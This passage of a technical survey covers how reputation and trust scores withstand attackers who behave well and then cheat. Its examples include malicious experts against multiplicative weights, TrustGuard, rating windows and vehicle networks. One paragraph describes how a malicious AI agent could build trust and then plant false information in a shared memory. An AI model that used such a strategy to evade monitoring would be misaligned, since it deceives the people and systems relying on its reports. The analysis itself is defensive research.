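Attackers can make all five ratings worthless to an aware user only if at most one adviser in 32 is honest. The user learns nothing only if all 32 patterns of true and false ratings are equally common among advisers as a whole. Honest advisers always produce the pattern with no lies, so if they make up more than 1/32 of advisers, that pattern is too common. With n ratings, the honest share can be at most 1 in 2ⁿ, so making ten ratings worthless would take at least 1,023 attackers for every honest adviser.

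General users can be misled for longer, because one apparent lie doesn't prove that an adviser is an attacker. The next table shows how many bits of information each type of user receives from five ratings, again with 80 per cent of advisers honest.

| User | Four truths, then one lie | Two truths, then three lies | Five lies | Most harmful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 4.28 | 2.83 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
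| Judges past ratings correctly 80% of the time | 4.28 | 3.33 | 2.79 | 2.79 or less |
| Aware | 4.28 | 4.28 | 4.28 | 3.29 |

A longer build phase never increases the total harm in this table, and it reduces the harm to users who can't check ratings perfectly. Wang and colleagues searched numerically for the most harmful strategies against general users. The best attackers sometimes started with a truthful rating, but never with a probability above one half. In the cases they examined, with two and five ratings, attackers faced the same 1 in 2ⁿ limit whenever the user's judgement was better than a coin toss.

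Muller, Wang and colleagues (2016) find in *How to Use Information Theory to Mitigate Unfair Rating Attacks* that observing transactions makes a system more robust. They also find that blocking suspicious advisers can only make it less robust, since an ideal user can ignore a useless rating and may learn something from a dishonest one.

Real users find it harder to tell which ratings were true, because honest people can disagree about the same seller. A user who dislikes a recommended restaurant can't be sure whether the adviser lied or just has different taste. Wang, Muller and colleagues prove in *Information Theoretical Analysis of Unfair Rating Attacks under Subjectivity* that such differences of opinion make attacks easier.

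### A malicious expert and a fixed rule

The second line of theory replaces the ideal user with a system that follows a fixed rule. *Optimal adversarial strategies in learning with expert advice* (Truong and Kiyavash, 2013) introduced a problem in which one of the experts advising a prediction system tries to make it fail.

The system uses the multiplicative weights rule. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. In each round the experts predict 0 or 1, and the system predicts the weighted average of their answers. Its loss is the distance between that average and the truth. The system then multiplies the weight of each expert who was wrong by a number ε between 0 and 1. This penalty doesn't depend on why the expert was wrong or whether its errors follow a pattern.

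Suppose there are two experts and ε is 1/2. The honest expert is right 80 per cent of the time. The malicious expert knows the truth and lies whenever it holds half the total weight. After a successful lie, its share drops to a third. It then tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which brings the malicious expert's share back to half.

| Round | Malicious expert | Honest expert | Malicious expert's share of the weight | System's loss |
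|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lies | right | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | tells the truth | right | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | tells the truth | right | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | tells the truth | wrong | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | lies | right | 1/2 | 0.50 |

The system loses 1.67 over these five rounds, whereas it would have lost 1 by following the honest expert alone. The long-run difference is smaller because these rounds include two lies but only one recovery. In the long run, the system loses an average of 0.227 per round, compared with 0.2 for the honest expert.

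The malicious expert gains because it lies when its weight is high and rebuilds its credibility by telling the truth when its weight is low. A lie adds 1/2 to the system's loss when the honest expert is right, while telling the truth when the honest expert is wrong reduces the loss by only 1/3. The attacker therefore gains 1/6 per cycle, and a cycle takes 6.25 rounds on average.

In the long run, the malicious and honest experts are each wrong in 20 per cent of rounds, so they would receive equal ratings if judged only by how often they are right. Yet the system that combines them does worse than either expert alone.

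### The best plan for the attacker

An attacker must be able to react to events to do this kind of lasting harm. *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) compares attackers who must fix their whole sequence of lies and truths in advance with attackers who can decide each round whether to lie.

For an attacker with a fixed plan, lying every time is close to optimal in a long game, but it does little harm. In the example, an expert who always lies adds 1/2 to the system's loss the first time the honest expert is right, then 1/3, then 1/5, and so on. These amounts add up to only 1.26, however long the game lasts. The attacker in the table exceeds that total by round 34, on average, and continues to do harm.

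Etesami and colleagues also describe a slightly better fixed plan. With an honest expert who is right 80 per cent of the time, the attacker repeats a cycle of one lie followed by four truths for the first half of the game, then lies throughout the second half. The first half is the con-man's cycle with θ = 4. In simulations of 10 to 26 rounds, this plan came very close to the best fixed plan and sometimes matched it.

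However, the extra harm per round from the cycle becomes negligible as the game gets longer. The schedule restores the attacker's weight only if the honest expert makes mistakes at the expected rate. In practice those mistakes come at random, so the attacker's weight drifts away from the level the schedule was designed for, and the attacker tells some of its lies when its weight is too low for them to have much effect.

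An attacker who can react avoids this problem by waiting for its weight to recover. Etesami and colleagues show how to calculate its best policy by working backwards from the last round. This is practical because the weight depends only on how many more mistakes one expert has made than the other, which leaves only a few possible weights to consider in each round. In their simulations, the best reactive policy always did more harm than the fixed plans, and the difference grew with the length of the game.

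In *Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction*, Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020) prove that if the honest expert is right with probability μ, the best reactive attacker keeps the system's average loss above 1 − μ forever. They also prove that the average can't exceed 1 − μ² in the long run. If μ is 0.8, these limits are 0.2 and 0.36.

When ε is 1/2 and both experts start with equal weight, the policy in the table achieves the highest possible long-run average. Telling several lies in a row and then repairing the damage over several rounds can't gain more per round. Over such a cycle, the attacker gains the difference between its highest and lowest share of the weight, but no single lie moves its share by more than 1/6, and a cycle with two lies takes twice as long as a cycle with one. An attacker that knows when the game will end can add a final series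 of lies, but their effect on the average disappears as the game gets longer.

These results depend on what the attacker knows and how the system measures its losses. The attacker in this model always knows the truth. Etesami and colleagues show that an attacker with no information about the outcomes can do no better than guess at random. Truong and Kiyavash prove that lying in every round is optimal under logarithmic loss, which penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. Each lie then does so much immediate damage that the attacker gains more by lying now than by preserving credibility for later.

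Dividing the same weight among more honest experts doesn't necessarily change how much harm an attacker can do. In a simulation by Etesami and colleagues, four equally accurate honest experts lost about as much to the attacker as one honest expert with their combined weight. Treating the four as one expert was a worse approximation when they differed in accuracy.

### Why the regret guarantee doesn't prevent this

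Multiplicative weights is popular because it comes with a guarantee about regret, which is the system's total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the experts' predictions. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the system's average loss can't stay above the honest expert's by a fixed amount. In the example, however, it stays 0.027 per round above the honest expert's forever.

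The explanation is that the guarantee requires the penalty to suit the length of the game. Write ε as e^(−η), so that a larger η means a harsher penalty. A standard bound that Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, use implies that with N experts and T rounds, regret is at most

ln N/η + ηT.

The first term is the loss from learning too slowly which expert is better. The second is the loss from overreacting to individual mistakes, and with a fixed η it can grow by the same amount every round. An ε of 1/2 corresponds to an η of 0.69, so under the bound the system can lose up to 0.69 more per round than the best expert. The attacker's 0.027 is well within that limit.

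The bound is lowest when η equals √(ln N/T). For two experts and 10,000 rounds, the designer multiplies an expert's weight by 0.992 after each mistake instead of 0.5. Regret is then at most 167, or less than 0.02 per round, and this per-round bound falls in longer games. But the designer has to know the number of rounds in advance to set η this way.

An adaptive version of the rule removes that requirement. After t rounds, an expert with m mistakes gets the weight e^(−ηₜm), where ηₜ decreases in proportion to 1/√t. With the constant Bayraktar and colleagues use, each mistake multiplies the weight by 0.79 at round 100 and by 0.98 at round 10,000. The system recalculates the weights from the whole record every round, so old and new mistakes count equally.

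Bayraktar and colleagues prove that the system's average loss under the adaptive rule approaches 1 − μ, whatever the malicious expert does. The system's expected loss exceeds the honest expert's by at most 118 over 10,000 rounds, and by at most 1,178 over a million rounds, or about 0.001 per round. No rule of this kind could be expected to reach a lower average, because when the attacker always lies, the system has nothing better to rely on than the honest expert.

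The milder penalties work by narrowing the difference in influence between the attacker's lies and its truthful reports, which the attacker exploits. If a lie barely changes the attacker's share of the weight, its truthful reports undo nearly all the harm from its lies.

The same rule also tolerates limited tampering with outcome feedback. Amir and colleagues study experts whose accuracy stays constant while an adversary falsifies the results reported to the system. The extra loss grows with the total amount of falsification but not with the number of rounds, provided one expert is clearly better than the others. An adversary who spoils the first C rounds of feedback can still make the system lose about C/2, because feedback from those rounds doesn't show which expert is better.

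*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) raises a broader objection to regret. The usual definition compares the system with what each expert actually said, and the paper argues that this comparison loses much of its meaning when an adversary reacts to the system's choices. For example, a mimic might finish with the best record because it told the truth whenever it had little weight. Regret would then compare the system with the mimic, but a system that had followed the mimic from the start would have heard more lies.

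Policy regret corrects for this by accounting for how the adversary would have behaved if the system had acted differently, but it is much harder to keep low. The 2012 paper proves that no learner that sees only the results of its own choices can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Such a guarantee becomes possible if the adversary remembers only a limited number of recent rounds. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) notes that a system can have low ordinary regret and high policy regret against the same adversary.

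This objection doesn't explain why the fixed rule fails in the two-expert example. The honest expert there doesn't react to the system, so its record is a fair benchmark, and the fixed rule does worse than that benchmark because the rule's penalty never shrinks.

The choice of standard matters in other versions of the game too. In *Prediction against a limited adversary*, Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang (2020) also let the forecaster choose its best strategy, while an adversary can overwrite one expert's result in each round. They show that regret can grow very differently depending on whether it compares the forecaster only with the best expert or partly with the average one.

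### Ideal users and fixed scores

The two theories differ on build phases mainly because an ideal user knows that attackers behave well at first. Suppose 80 per cent of advisers are honest, and the rest give 100 true ratings before they start lying. An ideal user who has seen 100 true ratings from an adviser is still only 80 per cent sure that the next one will be true, because attackers and honest advisers have identical records up to that point.

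The same adviser's Beta score would be 101/102, or 99 per cent. This overconfidence can make a rating worse than useless. Cross-entropy measures how surprised someone will be on average, even if their beliefs are wrong. For the next rating, it is 0.72 bits for the ideal user, 1 bit for someone who ignores the rating and treats the seller as a coin toss, and 1.35 bits for someone who trusts the Beta score. In this example, the Beta score does worse than ignoring the adviser after only 26 true ratings in the build phase. Muller and colleagues' advice never to block a suspicious adviser therefore doesn't apply to a system with a fixed score.

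Real systems are closer to the fixed rule than to the ideal user. The 2015 paper by Wang and colleagues tested three published trust models, TRAVOS, BLADE and MET, and found that none remained accurate under the most harmful attacks. A method that assumed such attacks did much better, and was also more accurate than the three models against weaker strategies.

Patient opponents can also exploit learning rules outside reputation systems. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) describes a growing literature on steering learners whose updates are easy to predict, such as multiplicative weights. A score that stops changing after a trial period is an extreme case of this predictability, and *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) found that an adaptive attacker could exploit such a score in networks of AI agents.

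### Equal stakes and a single decisive moment

Camouflage looks weak in the information-theoretic analysis partly because every rating counts equally. Against an aware user with five ratings, the attack that does the most total harm removes 1.71 bits of information, and camouflage removes 0.72. But camouflage can remove all 0.72 bits from the last rating, while the other attack removes only 0.25 bits from it.

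If the last decision is 50 times as important as each of the others, camouflage does 36.1 units of harm and the other attack does 13.9. Camouflage becomes the more harmful attack once the last decision is about 3.1 times as important as each earlier one. No strategy can do more harm than camouflage to a single rating chosen in advance, even against an ideal user, who can't be fooled by a good record. At least 80 per cent of ratings are always true, so such a user can't lose more than 0.72 bits on any one of them.

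The malicious-expert results have the same limitation, because they average losses over many rounds of equal importance. Suppose a mimic tells the truth for 10,000 rounds under the adaptive rule, while the honest expert makes about 2,000 mistakes. The mimic then has nearly all the weight. If it lies in every round after that, it keeps most of the weight for about 2,500 rounds, until it has made as many mistakes as the honest expert.

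During those 2,500 rounds the system loses about 2,000 more than it would have lost by following the honest expert. The regret guarantee still holds, because the system had saved about 2,000 during the build phase by relying on the mimic's superior knowledge. But if decisions in the exploitation phase are 50 times as important as those in the build phase, the system saves about 2,000 and loses about 100,000, which is another example of value imbalance. A bound on total damage, such as the influence limiter's, therefore has to weight losses by the importance of the decisions.

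For a single important decision, the probability that the system decides correctly is a more suitable measure. Wang, Muller and Sun (2024), in *Provably Secure Decisions based on Potentially Malicious Information*, define robustness as the lowest probability of a correct decision that attackers can cause by choosing what information to provide. They give a decision rule that is optimal on this measure when the system selects its sources independently. If colluding attackers can influence which sources it selects, finding the best rule is NP-hard in general, though simpler rules are optimal in some cases.

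## Does longer memory or harsher punishment stop the attack?

Longer memory and harsher punishment make a mimicry attack harder, but an attacker who knows the rules can work around both. They also hurt honest participants, because a system that records only whether outcomes are right or wrong can't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. To show how much, this section applies each rule to an honest agent that gets one task in ten wrong, at random.

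### How TrustGuard measures the cost of an attack

Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, designed a score for peer-to-peer networks that has to withstand nodes alternating between good and bad behaviour. They begin by defining what such an attack costs. A node's behaviour at any moment is the share of its transactions that it carries out honestly, and its trust is the system's score for it. Both lie between 0 and 1. The attacker's cost is the long-run average of behaviour minus trust:

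cost = lim (1/t) ∫₀ᵗ (behaviour − trust) dx, as t → ∞.

The difference between a node's behavior and its reputation score is positive while the node is rebuilding its reputation, because it behaves better than its score suggests, and negative while it exploits a score it no longer deserves. Srivatsa and colleagues want the cost to be as high as possible for malicious nodes and trust to be close to 1 for good nodes.

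This cost differs from lost profit. It is zero for a node that always cheats and that nobody trusts, and also zero for an honest node that everyone trusts. Every interval counts equally, so the measure ignores value imbalance.

### One step of the score

TrustGuard divides time into intervals. R is the average of the reports on a node in the current interval, H summarises its earlier intervals up to a fixed limit, and D = R − H is the change. The score is

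trust = αR + βH + γD,

where γ takes one value, γ₁, when behaviour improves and another, γ₂, when it gets worse. In one test α was 0.1, β was 0.9, γ₁ was 0.05 and γ₂ was 0.2, with a memory of 15 intervals.

If a node with a spotless history cheats in every transaction for one interval, R is 0, H is 1 and D is −1, so its trust is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.7. If H is a plain average and the node keeps cheating, its trust doesn't fall below 0.5 until the sixth bad interval. Conversely, a node that has had 15 bad intervals scores just 0.15 in its first perfect one.

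With these values, substituting R − H for D in the extra term gives a trust score of 0.3R + 0.7H when behaviour gets worse and 0.15R + 0.85H when it improves. The score is therefore a weighted average in which the latest interval counts twice as much when behaviour gets worse as when it improves.

The paper recommends a much harsher penalty than the one it tests. It advises setting γ₂, the weight on falls, above β, the weight on history, but in its tests γ₂ is below β. If γ₂ were 0.95 and β stayed at 0.9, one bad interval after a spotless history would take trust to −0.05. The net weight on history during a fall would also be negative, so a node with a better past would get a lower score for the same lapse. The test values make more sense than the recommendation, but they leave a mimic with most of its trust after the first betrayal.

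A system can also punish bad behavior more harshly by changing how it computes H, the summary of an agent's past scores. Srivatsa and colleagues compare averages with a pessimistic summary that weights each past interval by 1/R, where R is the interval's score. This makes H the harmonic mean. If one of the last 15 intervals scored 0.1 and the rest were perfect, the plain average is 0.94 and the pessimistic summary is 0.625. In their simulations, agents gained trust more slowly and lost it faster with the pessimistic summary.

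The plain average does little harm to the honest agent that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If each interval contains one task, the agent's trust averages 0.915 after a right answer and 0.63 after a wrong one, or 0.887 overall. The pessimistic summary does much more harm. If the system records a failure as 0.01 to avoid dividing by zero, a single failure among the last 15 tasks pulls H down to 0.13, and this agent has at least one failure in 15 tasks 79 per cent of the time. Longer intervals would average out its mistakes, but they would also give a mimic more time before its score changed.

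### What longer memory bought in the simulations

Srivatsa and colleagues simulated a network of 1,024 nodes, a random share of them malicious. Each malicious node followed one of four patterns: switching between good and bad behavior at regular intervals, switching at random intervals, picking a random level of honesty and keeping it for a random period, or varying smoothly like a sine wave. The attacker's costs for these patterns, in that order, were in the ratio 1 : 2.28 : 2.08 : 1.36, so regular switching had the lowest cost.

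With switching every ten intervals, memories of 5, 10 and 15 intervals produced costs in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02. The runs with 5- and 15-interval memories also used different values of α and β, so memory length alone may not explain the differences in cost.

The score's formula suggests a smaller benefit. If trust is a plain average of past behaviour, trust and behaviour have the same long-run mean, so the attacker's cost is zero however long the memory is. The simulations likewise found almost zero cost for a score without TrustGuard's adjustments. With those adjustments and a plain average for H, the cost is (γ₂ − γ₁) times the average of D over all intervals, counting falls as zero. For a node that alternates ten perfect intervals with ten wholly bad ones, this gives 0.023, 0.041 and 0.045 for the three memories, a ratio of 0.55 : 1 : 1.09. The threefold jump must therefore depend on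 something else in the simulation, possibly the way it summarised history.

An attacker who knows the length of the memory can also adapt to it. Srivatsa and colleagues conclude that the attacker does best by alternating honest and dishonest phases of exactly that length. They reason from the memory limit and do not search over schedules. With a memory of five intervals, five honest intervals clear the record, and a sixth adds nothing. By the cost measure alone, even longer phases would be better for the attacker, since the measure approaches zero for a node that spends long stretches cheating without being trusted, but such a node would also have few victims.

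### Fading memories

A longer memory takes more storage and computing time, which matters when thousands of machines keep records on one another. TrustGuard reduces this burden by keeping recent history in detail and older history in coarse averages, a method Srivatsa and colleagues call fading memories. The first stored value covers one interval, and each later value covers twice as many as the one before it. Eight values therefore cover 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 128 = 255 intervals, which Srivatsa and colleagues round to 256.

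The system can update these averages without the original records. After each interval, it sets the average for a block of 2ʲ intervals to (2ʲ − 1)/2ʲ of its old value plus 1/2ʲ of the average for the next more recent block.

In the simulation, a node behaved badly for 100 intervals at a time. Its trust recovered in ten intervals under an ordinary ten-interval memory, but not under fading memories. With exact averages and the weights from the example above, a node that had alternated between 100 good and 100 bad intervals would have a trust of only 0.67 after its latest 100 good ones. An honest node repaired after 100 faulty intervals would be held back in the same way.

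Srivatsa and colleagues acknowledge that a node can still erase its past by behaving well for 256 intervals. Longer memory also doesn't help with reports that haven't arrived. TrustGuard requires nodes to exchange signed proof of each transaction, and a third party that is only sometimes online settles disputes. When that party goes offline, a trusted node can stop handing over its proofs, and its score will not fall until the party returns. Srivatsa and colleagues point out that the attack takes much less effort because of this reputation lag.

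### Forgetting factors

A forgetting factor shortens or lengthens memory without a sharp cut-off. The table shows an exponential average with three values of this factor. The mimic in the fourth column lies whenever its score is at least 0.95 and is otherwise honest.

| Forgetting factor | Lies that take a perfect score below 0.5 | Honest acts that take a score from 0 to 0.95 | How often the mimic can lie | Typical swing in the score of an honest agent wrong 10% of the time |
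|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 1 act in 6 | ±0.15 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 29 | 1 act in 12 | ±0.07 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 299 | 1 act in 18 | ±0.02 |

Longer memory helps against the patient, repeating mimic and gives honest agents steadier scores. But it lets an attacker who wants only one burst of lies tell 69 before its score falls below one half. It also means that an honest agent that has fixed a fault needs 299 good acts to show it. Even a perfect memory would let the repeating mimic lie one time in twenty, as the Beta score does.

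*An Adaptive Probabilistic Trust Model and its Evaluation* (Hang, Wang and Singh, 2008) tested forgetting against a camouflage attack, in which recommenders were honest for half of a 20-cycle simulation and then turned malicious. It used forgetting factors of 1, 0.6 and 0.2 (discount rates of 0, 0.4 and 0.8). With no forgetting, the estimated probability that a recommender was reliable fell only to 0.5 by the end, because half of the evidence was still favorable. The estimate fell faster and further with a factor of 0.6, and fastest with 0.2.

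However, at 0.2 the estimate was always fairly uncertain. With a forgetting factor of λ, the evidence in a score is worth at most 1/(1 − λ) fresh observations, which is 2.5 at 0.6 and only 1.25 at 0.2. The system reacts quickly at 0.2 because the score contains little evidence about the recommender besides the latest observation.

Wang, Hang and Singh (2014), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, adjust the forgetting factor automatically. The system checks how well an agent's history predicts its latest results, as it would check an adviser's report, and gives the history less weight if it predicts badly. For a history of 90 per cent good transactions, their formula rates the accuracy at 0.95 if 45 of the next 50 are good, and at 0.12 if all 50 are bad. An honest agent that is steadily wrong 10 per cent of the time therefore keeps the benefit of a long record.

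Their test cases included an agent that was good 90 per cent of the time and a "scam artist" that turned bad halfway through. They assume that agents don't respond to rewards or penalties, but a mimic does. When a mimic returns to honest behaviour, its bad episode becomes a poor predictor of what it does now, so the same mechanism reduces the weight of the evidence against it.

*An Efficient Recommendation Filtering-based Trust Model for Securing Internet of Things* (2025) compares a scheme that gives recent behaviour more weight with one that keeps a record of past behaviour and increases its penalty with the number of bad transactions. The first scheme's score for an on-off attacker depended on the order of the good and bad phases, while the second gave a consistent score in either order. Under the second scheme, a mimic gains no advantage by finishing on a good phase. But a score that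 ignores order also can't distinguish an agent that has improved from one that has just turned bad.

### How long should a rating window be?

Many marketplaces show a seller's average rating over a fixed number of recent sales. Aperjis and Johari (2010), in *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces*, look for the window length that makes honesty the seller's best choice under the widest range of conditions.

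A simple model shows why the best memory length is neither very short nor very long. Suppose buyers pay in proportion to a seller's Beta score over the last n sales, and the seller's record is otherwise perfect. One lie lowers the score by 1/(n + 2) for the next n sales. With a discount factor of δ, the lie costs the seller (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)/(n + 2), measured in full payments. If the window is short, buyers have so little evidence that, after allowing for chance, they don't change the price much in response to any one rating. If it is long, much of the loss comes so far in the future that it hardly matters to the seller.

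| Window | Cost of one lie, δ = 0.95 | Cost of one lie, δ = 0.99 | Chance that an honest agent wrong 10% of the time shows 80% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sale | 0.32 | 0.33 | 10% |
| 8 sales | 0.64 | 0.76 | 19% |
| 20 sales | 0.55 | 0.82 | 13% |
| 100 sales | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.2% |

The best window is 8 sales for the less patient seller and 19 for the more patient one. A marketplace that chose 100 sales to protect honest sellers from bad luck would lose most of its influence over the less patient seller. Improvement would also take longer to show, because a seller that had fixed a problem would need 100 more sales to clear its old ratings.

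In this model, no window can deter a lie that gains more than one full payment, because the lie costs the seller a total of n/(n + 2) payments, which is always less than one. The earlier threshold of 20 came from permanent exclusion, which is a far heavier penalty than a slightly lower price. A marketplace can add exclusion by setting a minimum score, but a minimum score has the same weakness here as with an exponential average. If sellers must stay above 80 per cent over 20 sales, a mimic can safely cheat on three in every 20, while the honest seller breaches the limit 13 per cent of the time.

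### Models that expect behaviour to change

A system can try to detect when an agent's behaviour changed instead of discounting the past at a fixed rate. In a hidden Markov model, the agent is in one of several states that the system can't see, and it moves between them at random. The system uses Bayes' rule to estimate the current state from the observed results.

Suppose an agent is either in an honest state, where it is right 90 per cent of the time, or a dishonest one, where it is right 10 per cent of the time, and has a 2 per cent chance of switching per task. After a long run of right answers, the model puts the probability that the agent is honest close to 100 per cent. One wrong answer lowers that probability to 83 per cent, and two in a row lower it to 33. An honest agent gets two in a row wrong about once in 110 tasks, so it comes under suspicion fairly often, but two right answers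 are then enough to bring the probability back to 97 per cent.

Such quick recovery is fair to honest agents but also very useful to a mimic. An attacker that lies on every third task is wrong far more often than the honest agent, yet its estimated probability of being honest never falls below 81 per cent. The model fails because it assumes that dishonest answers come in runs, while the attacker chooses when to lie. A model with more states could learn a regular cycle, but the attacker could then vary its timing.

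*Towards Time-Aware Context-Aware Deep Trust Prediction in Online Social Networks* (2020) lists hidden Markov models as one of the main ways to predict trust that changes over time, but warns that such approaches may fail when users change their behaviour strategically.

Change-point detection tries to detect when an agent's behaviour stopped matching its old record. *Addressing Common Vulnerabilities of Reputation Systems for Electronic Commerce* (Yao, Ruohomaa and Xu, 2012) describes one version, called reputation epochs. An epoch is a period of consistent behaviour. The system starts a new epoch when behaviour changes and can give the latest epochs more weight.

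A standard way to detect a change in an agent's behaviour is to keep a running suspicion score. Each wrong answer might add 3 points and each right answer subtract 1, with a minimum of zero and an alarm at 9. An agent that starts lying every time sets off the alarm by its third lie, however long its honest record. An honest agent that is wrong 10 per cent of the time sets it off by chance about once every 515 tasks. A mimic that keeps repeating one lie and then three truths never scores above 3, although it is wrong 25 per cent of the time.

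This method is good at catching a mimic that goes through one build phase and then lies continuously, the case that long averages handle worst. It can also help an honest agent that improves, because the system can set aside the old record once it detects the change. But if the system does this for everyone, a mimic can clear its record by behaving well long enough to start a new epoch.

### Slow gain and fast loss

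Yao and colleagues report that many believe a good reputation should be slow to gain and quick to lose. Of the 20 systems they compared, only six had any measure against changing behaviour, and one of those, PET, relied on this principle. AER also follows it, with penalties that grow with each defection and never relax.

A simple version closes a share a of the gap between the score and 1 after each success, and removes a larger share b of the score after each failure. If an agent succeeds with probability q, its score settles around

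q / (q + (1 − q)b/a).

If b is five times a, an honest agent that is wrong 10 per cent of the time settles at a score of around 0.64, whereas a plain average would give it 0.90. A mimic that knows the truth and lies at random on one task in twenty settles at around 0.79. The harsher rule penalises the less accurate agent more, and here that is the honest one. Raising the penalty lowers both scores but does not change their order.

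Asymmetry works better when the penalty also depends on how much was at stake. *IPEK* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) applies this to vehicles that warn each other about road hazards. Other vehicles that witness the same event check each report against what they saw. With the settings in the paper, one lie about a critical event lowers a vehicle's trust from 0.8 to 0.265. The vehicle then needs 43 correct reports on trivial events, or nine on critical ones, to return to 0.8. This makes value imbalance much less attractive, since a mimic that is honest only about potholes has to report many of them for each accident it conceals.

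Harsher punishment also lowers an honest agent's trust score. If the agent is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the paper's formula gives it a score of about 0.83 on trivial events and 0.65 on critical ones. IPEK reduces the penalty when the vehicles were far from the event, where honest errors are more likely. At the greatest distance, this would raise the score on critical events to 0.74 for the same error rate.

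Abasıkeleş-Turgut simulated 150 vehicles for 1,000 seconds. Honest vehicles misperceived events up to 10 per cent of the time, depending on their distance. In the on-off attack, malicious vehicles hid hazards during the first half of every 40-second period, whatever the hazard's importance. In some runs they also sent false ratings of other vehicles during those periods. The table compares IPEK with a Beta score with no forgetting factor. Both systems expelled a vehicle if its score stayed below a limit for three rounds.

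| Attackers | Their ratings of others | Attackers expelled, IPEK / Beta | Honest vehicles expelled, IPEK / Beta | Average seconds to expel an attacker, IPEK / Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | honest | 99.3% / 98.6% | 1.0% / 8.7% | 277 / 172 |
| 25% | false during attacks | 88.8% / 95.6% | 15.5% / 29.7% | 445 / 199 |
| 30% | false during attacks | 55.2% / 94.1% | 49.5% / 39.6% | 422 / 210 |

With 25 per cent attackers, IPEK expelled far fewer honest vehicles but took longer to expel the attackers. With 30 per cent attackers and false ratings, it expelled almost as large a share of honest vehicles as of attackers. Once attackers make up most of the witnesses to a vehicle's reports, their view becomes the consensus, and the system penalises honest vehicles for disagreeing.

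These results do not show how much of the benefit comes from slow gain and fast loss, because none of the five variants in the study removed that asymmetry. IPEK also checks whether each vehicle's ratings of others systematically differ from the consensus. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut removed that check, the system did no better than chance against attackers that sent false ratings.

The link between penalties and importance was tested separately, with mixed results. One measure was the chance that a randomly chosen attacker would score lower than a randomly chosen honest vehicle. When 25 per cent of vehicles were attackers sending false ratings, the link raised this chance from 0.84 to 0.90 against attackers that lied only about severe events. It lowered the chance from 0.91 to 0.88 against on-off attackers, which ignored importance.

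Faster punishment also expelled more honest vehicles. Against attackers that lied about severe events, Abasıkeleş-Turgut tried expelling vehicles after one bad round instead of three. The average delay fell from 251 seconds to 137, but the share of honest vehicles expelled rose from 7.8 to 21.4 per cent.

Other recent designs use a milder form of slow gain. *Trustworthy mobile edge caching* (2026), which covers servers that store data near mobile users, adds a correction that stops a server from earning high trust through only a few good interactions. This lengthens the build phase, which deters a hurried attacker more than a patient one.

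*SuperLocalMemory* (2026) scores AI agents that write to a shared memory, where a malicious agent could plant false information. Every agent starts with a trust score of 1. Good signs add 0.01 to 0.02, and bad signs subtract 0.02 to 0.03. An agent whose score falls below 0.3 can no longer write or delete. If each good act earns 0.01 and each bad one loses 0.03, an honest agent can be wrong up to a quarter of the time without a lasting fall in its score, and a mimic can plant false information just as often.

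The system also makes each change in trust smaller as the agent's record grows, dividing it by 1 + 0.01n after n signals. This keeps trust built over a long history from changing suddenly. A new agent's trust falls below 0.3 after 27 pieces of flagged content in a row. After 1,000 good signals, it takes 289 pieces to fall that low, even if trust can't rise above 1. A mimic that completes a long build phase can therefore plant more than ten times as much flagged content before the system blocks it.

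## Can the total damage be bounded by proof?

Two lines of work prove a limit on an attacker's net damage, meaning the harm it causes minus the help it gives, however it times its honesty and lies. The simpler one treats reputation as an allowance for harm. A participant starts with a small allowance, earns more by helping, and uses it up by causing harm. Both limits offer much less protection when one decision matters far more than the rest, when outcomes arrive late, or when nobody can undo the harm.

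### The influence limiter

A recommender system uses some people's ratings to predict what another person, the target, will like. In their 2008 letter *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami explain the influence limiter, an algorithm they had published the year before. They compare it to a prediction market, where traders profit by moving the price closer to the truth.

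Raters act one after another. Suppose the current prediction is p, and the system would predict q if it fully accepted the next rater's opinion. That rater's reputation R determines how far the prediction moves towards q:

β = min(1, R)

new prediction = (1 − β)p + βq

When the target later rates the item, the system compares the errors of p and q and updates the rater's reputation:

R becomes R + β × (error of p − error of q).

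The error lies between 0 and 1. It could be, for example, the squared distance from the target's own rating.

Every rater starts with a reputation of c/n, where n is the number of fake identities the designer wants to withstand and c is the total damage the designer will accept. Under mild technical assumptions, an attacker with n identities can do at most c damage, however few honest raters there are. Damage means the error that the attacker's ratings added when submitted, minus the error they removed, summed over all items.

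The proof has two steps. First, a rater's reputation can't fall below zero, because β never exceeds R and no single error exceeds 1. Second, a rating never does more harm than the reputation the rater loses for it, because with squared error, moving a fraction β of the way towards a bad prediction does at most a fraction β of the harm of moving all the way. A rater who starts with a reputation of c/n therefore can't do more than c/n of net damage.

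The system keeps separate reputations for each target, so an attacker who misleads a thousand targets can do up to 1,000c of damage. Resnick and Sami leave the question of how to safely pool evidence from several targets to future work.

### Three truths and two lies

Suppose an attacker starts with a reputation of 0.1. In each round, the right answer is 1 and the prediction is 0.5 before the attacker votes. The attacker tells the truth three times and then lies twice.

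| Round | Attacker | Reputation before | New prediction | Effect on error | Reputation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tells the truth | 0.100 | 0.55 | −0.048 | 0.125 |
| 2 | tells the truth | 0.125 | 0.56 | −0.059 | 0.156 |
| 3 | tells the truth | 0.156 | 0.58 | −0.072 | 0.195 |
| 4 | lies | 0.195 | 0.40 | +0.107 | 0.049 |
| 5 | lies | 0.049 | 0.48 | +0.025 | 0.012 |

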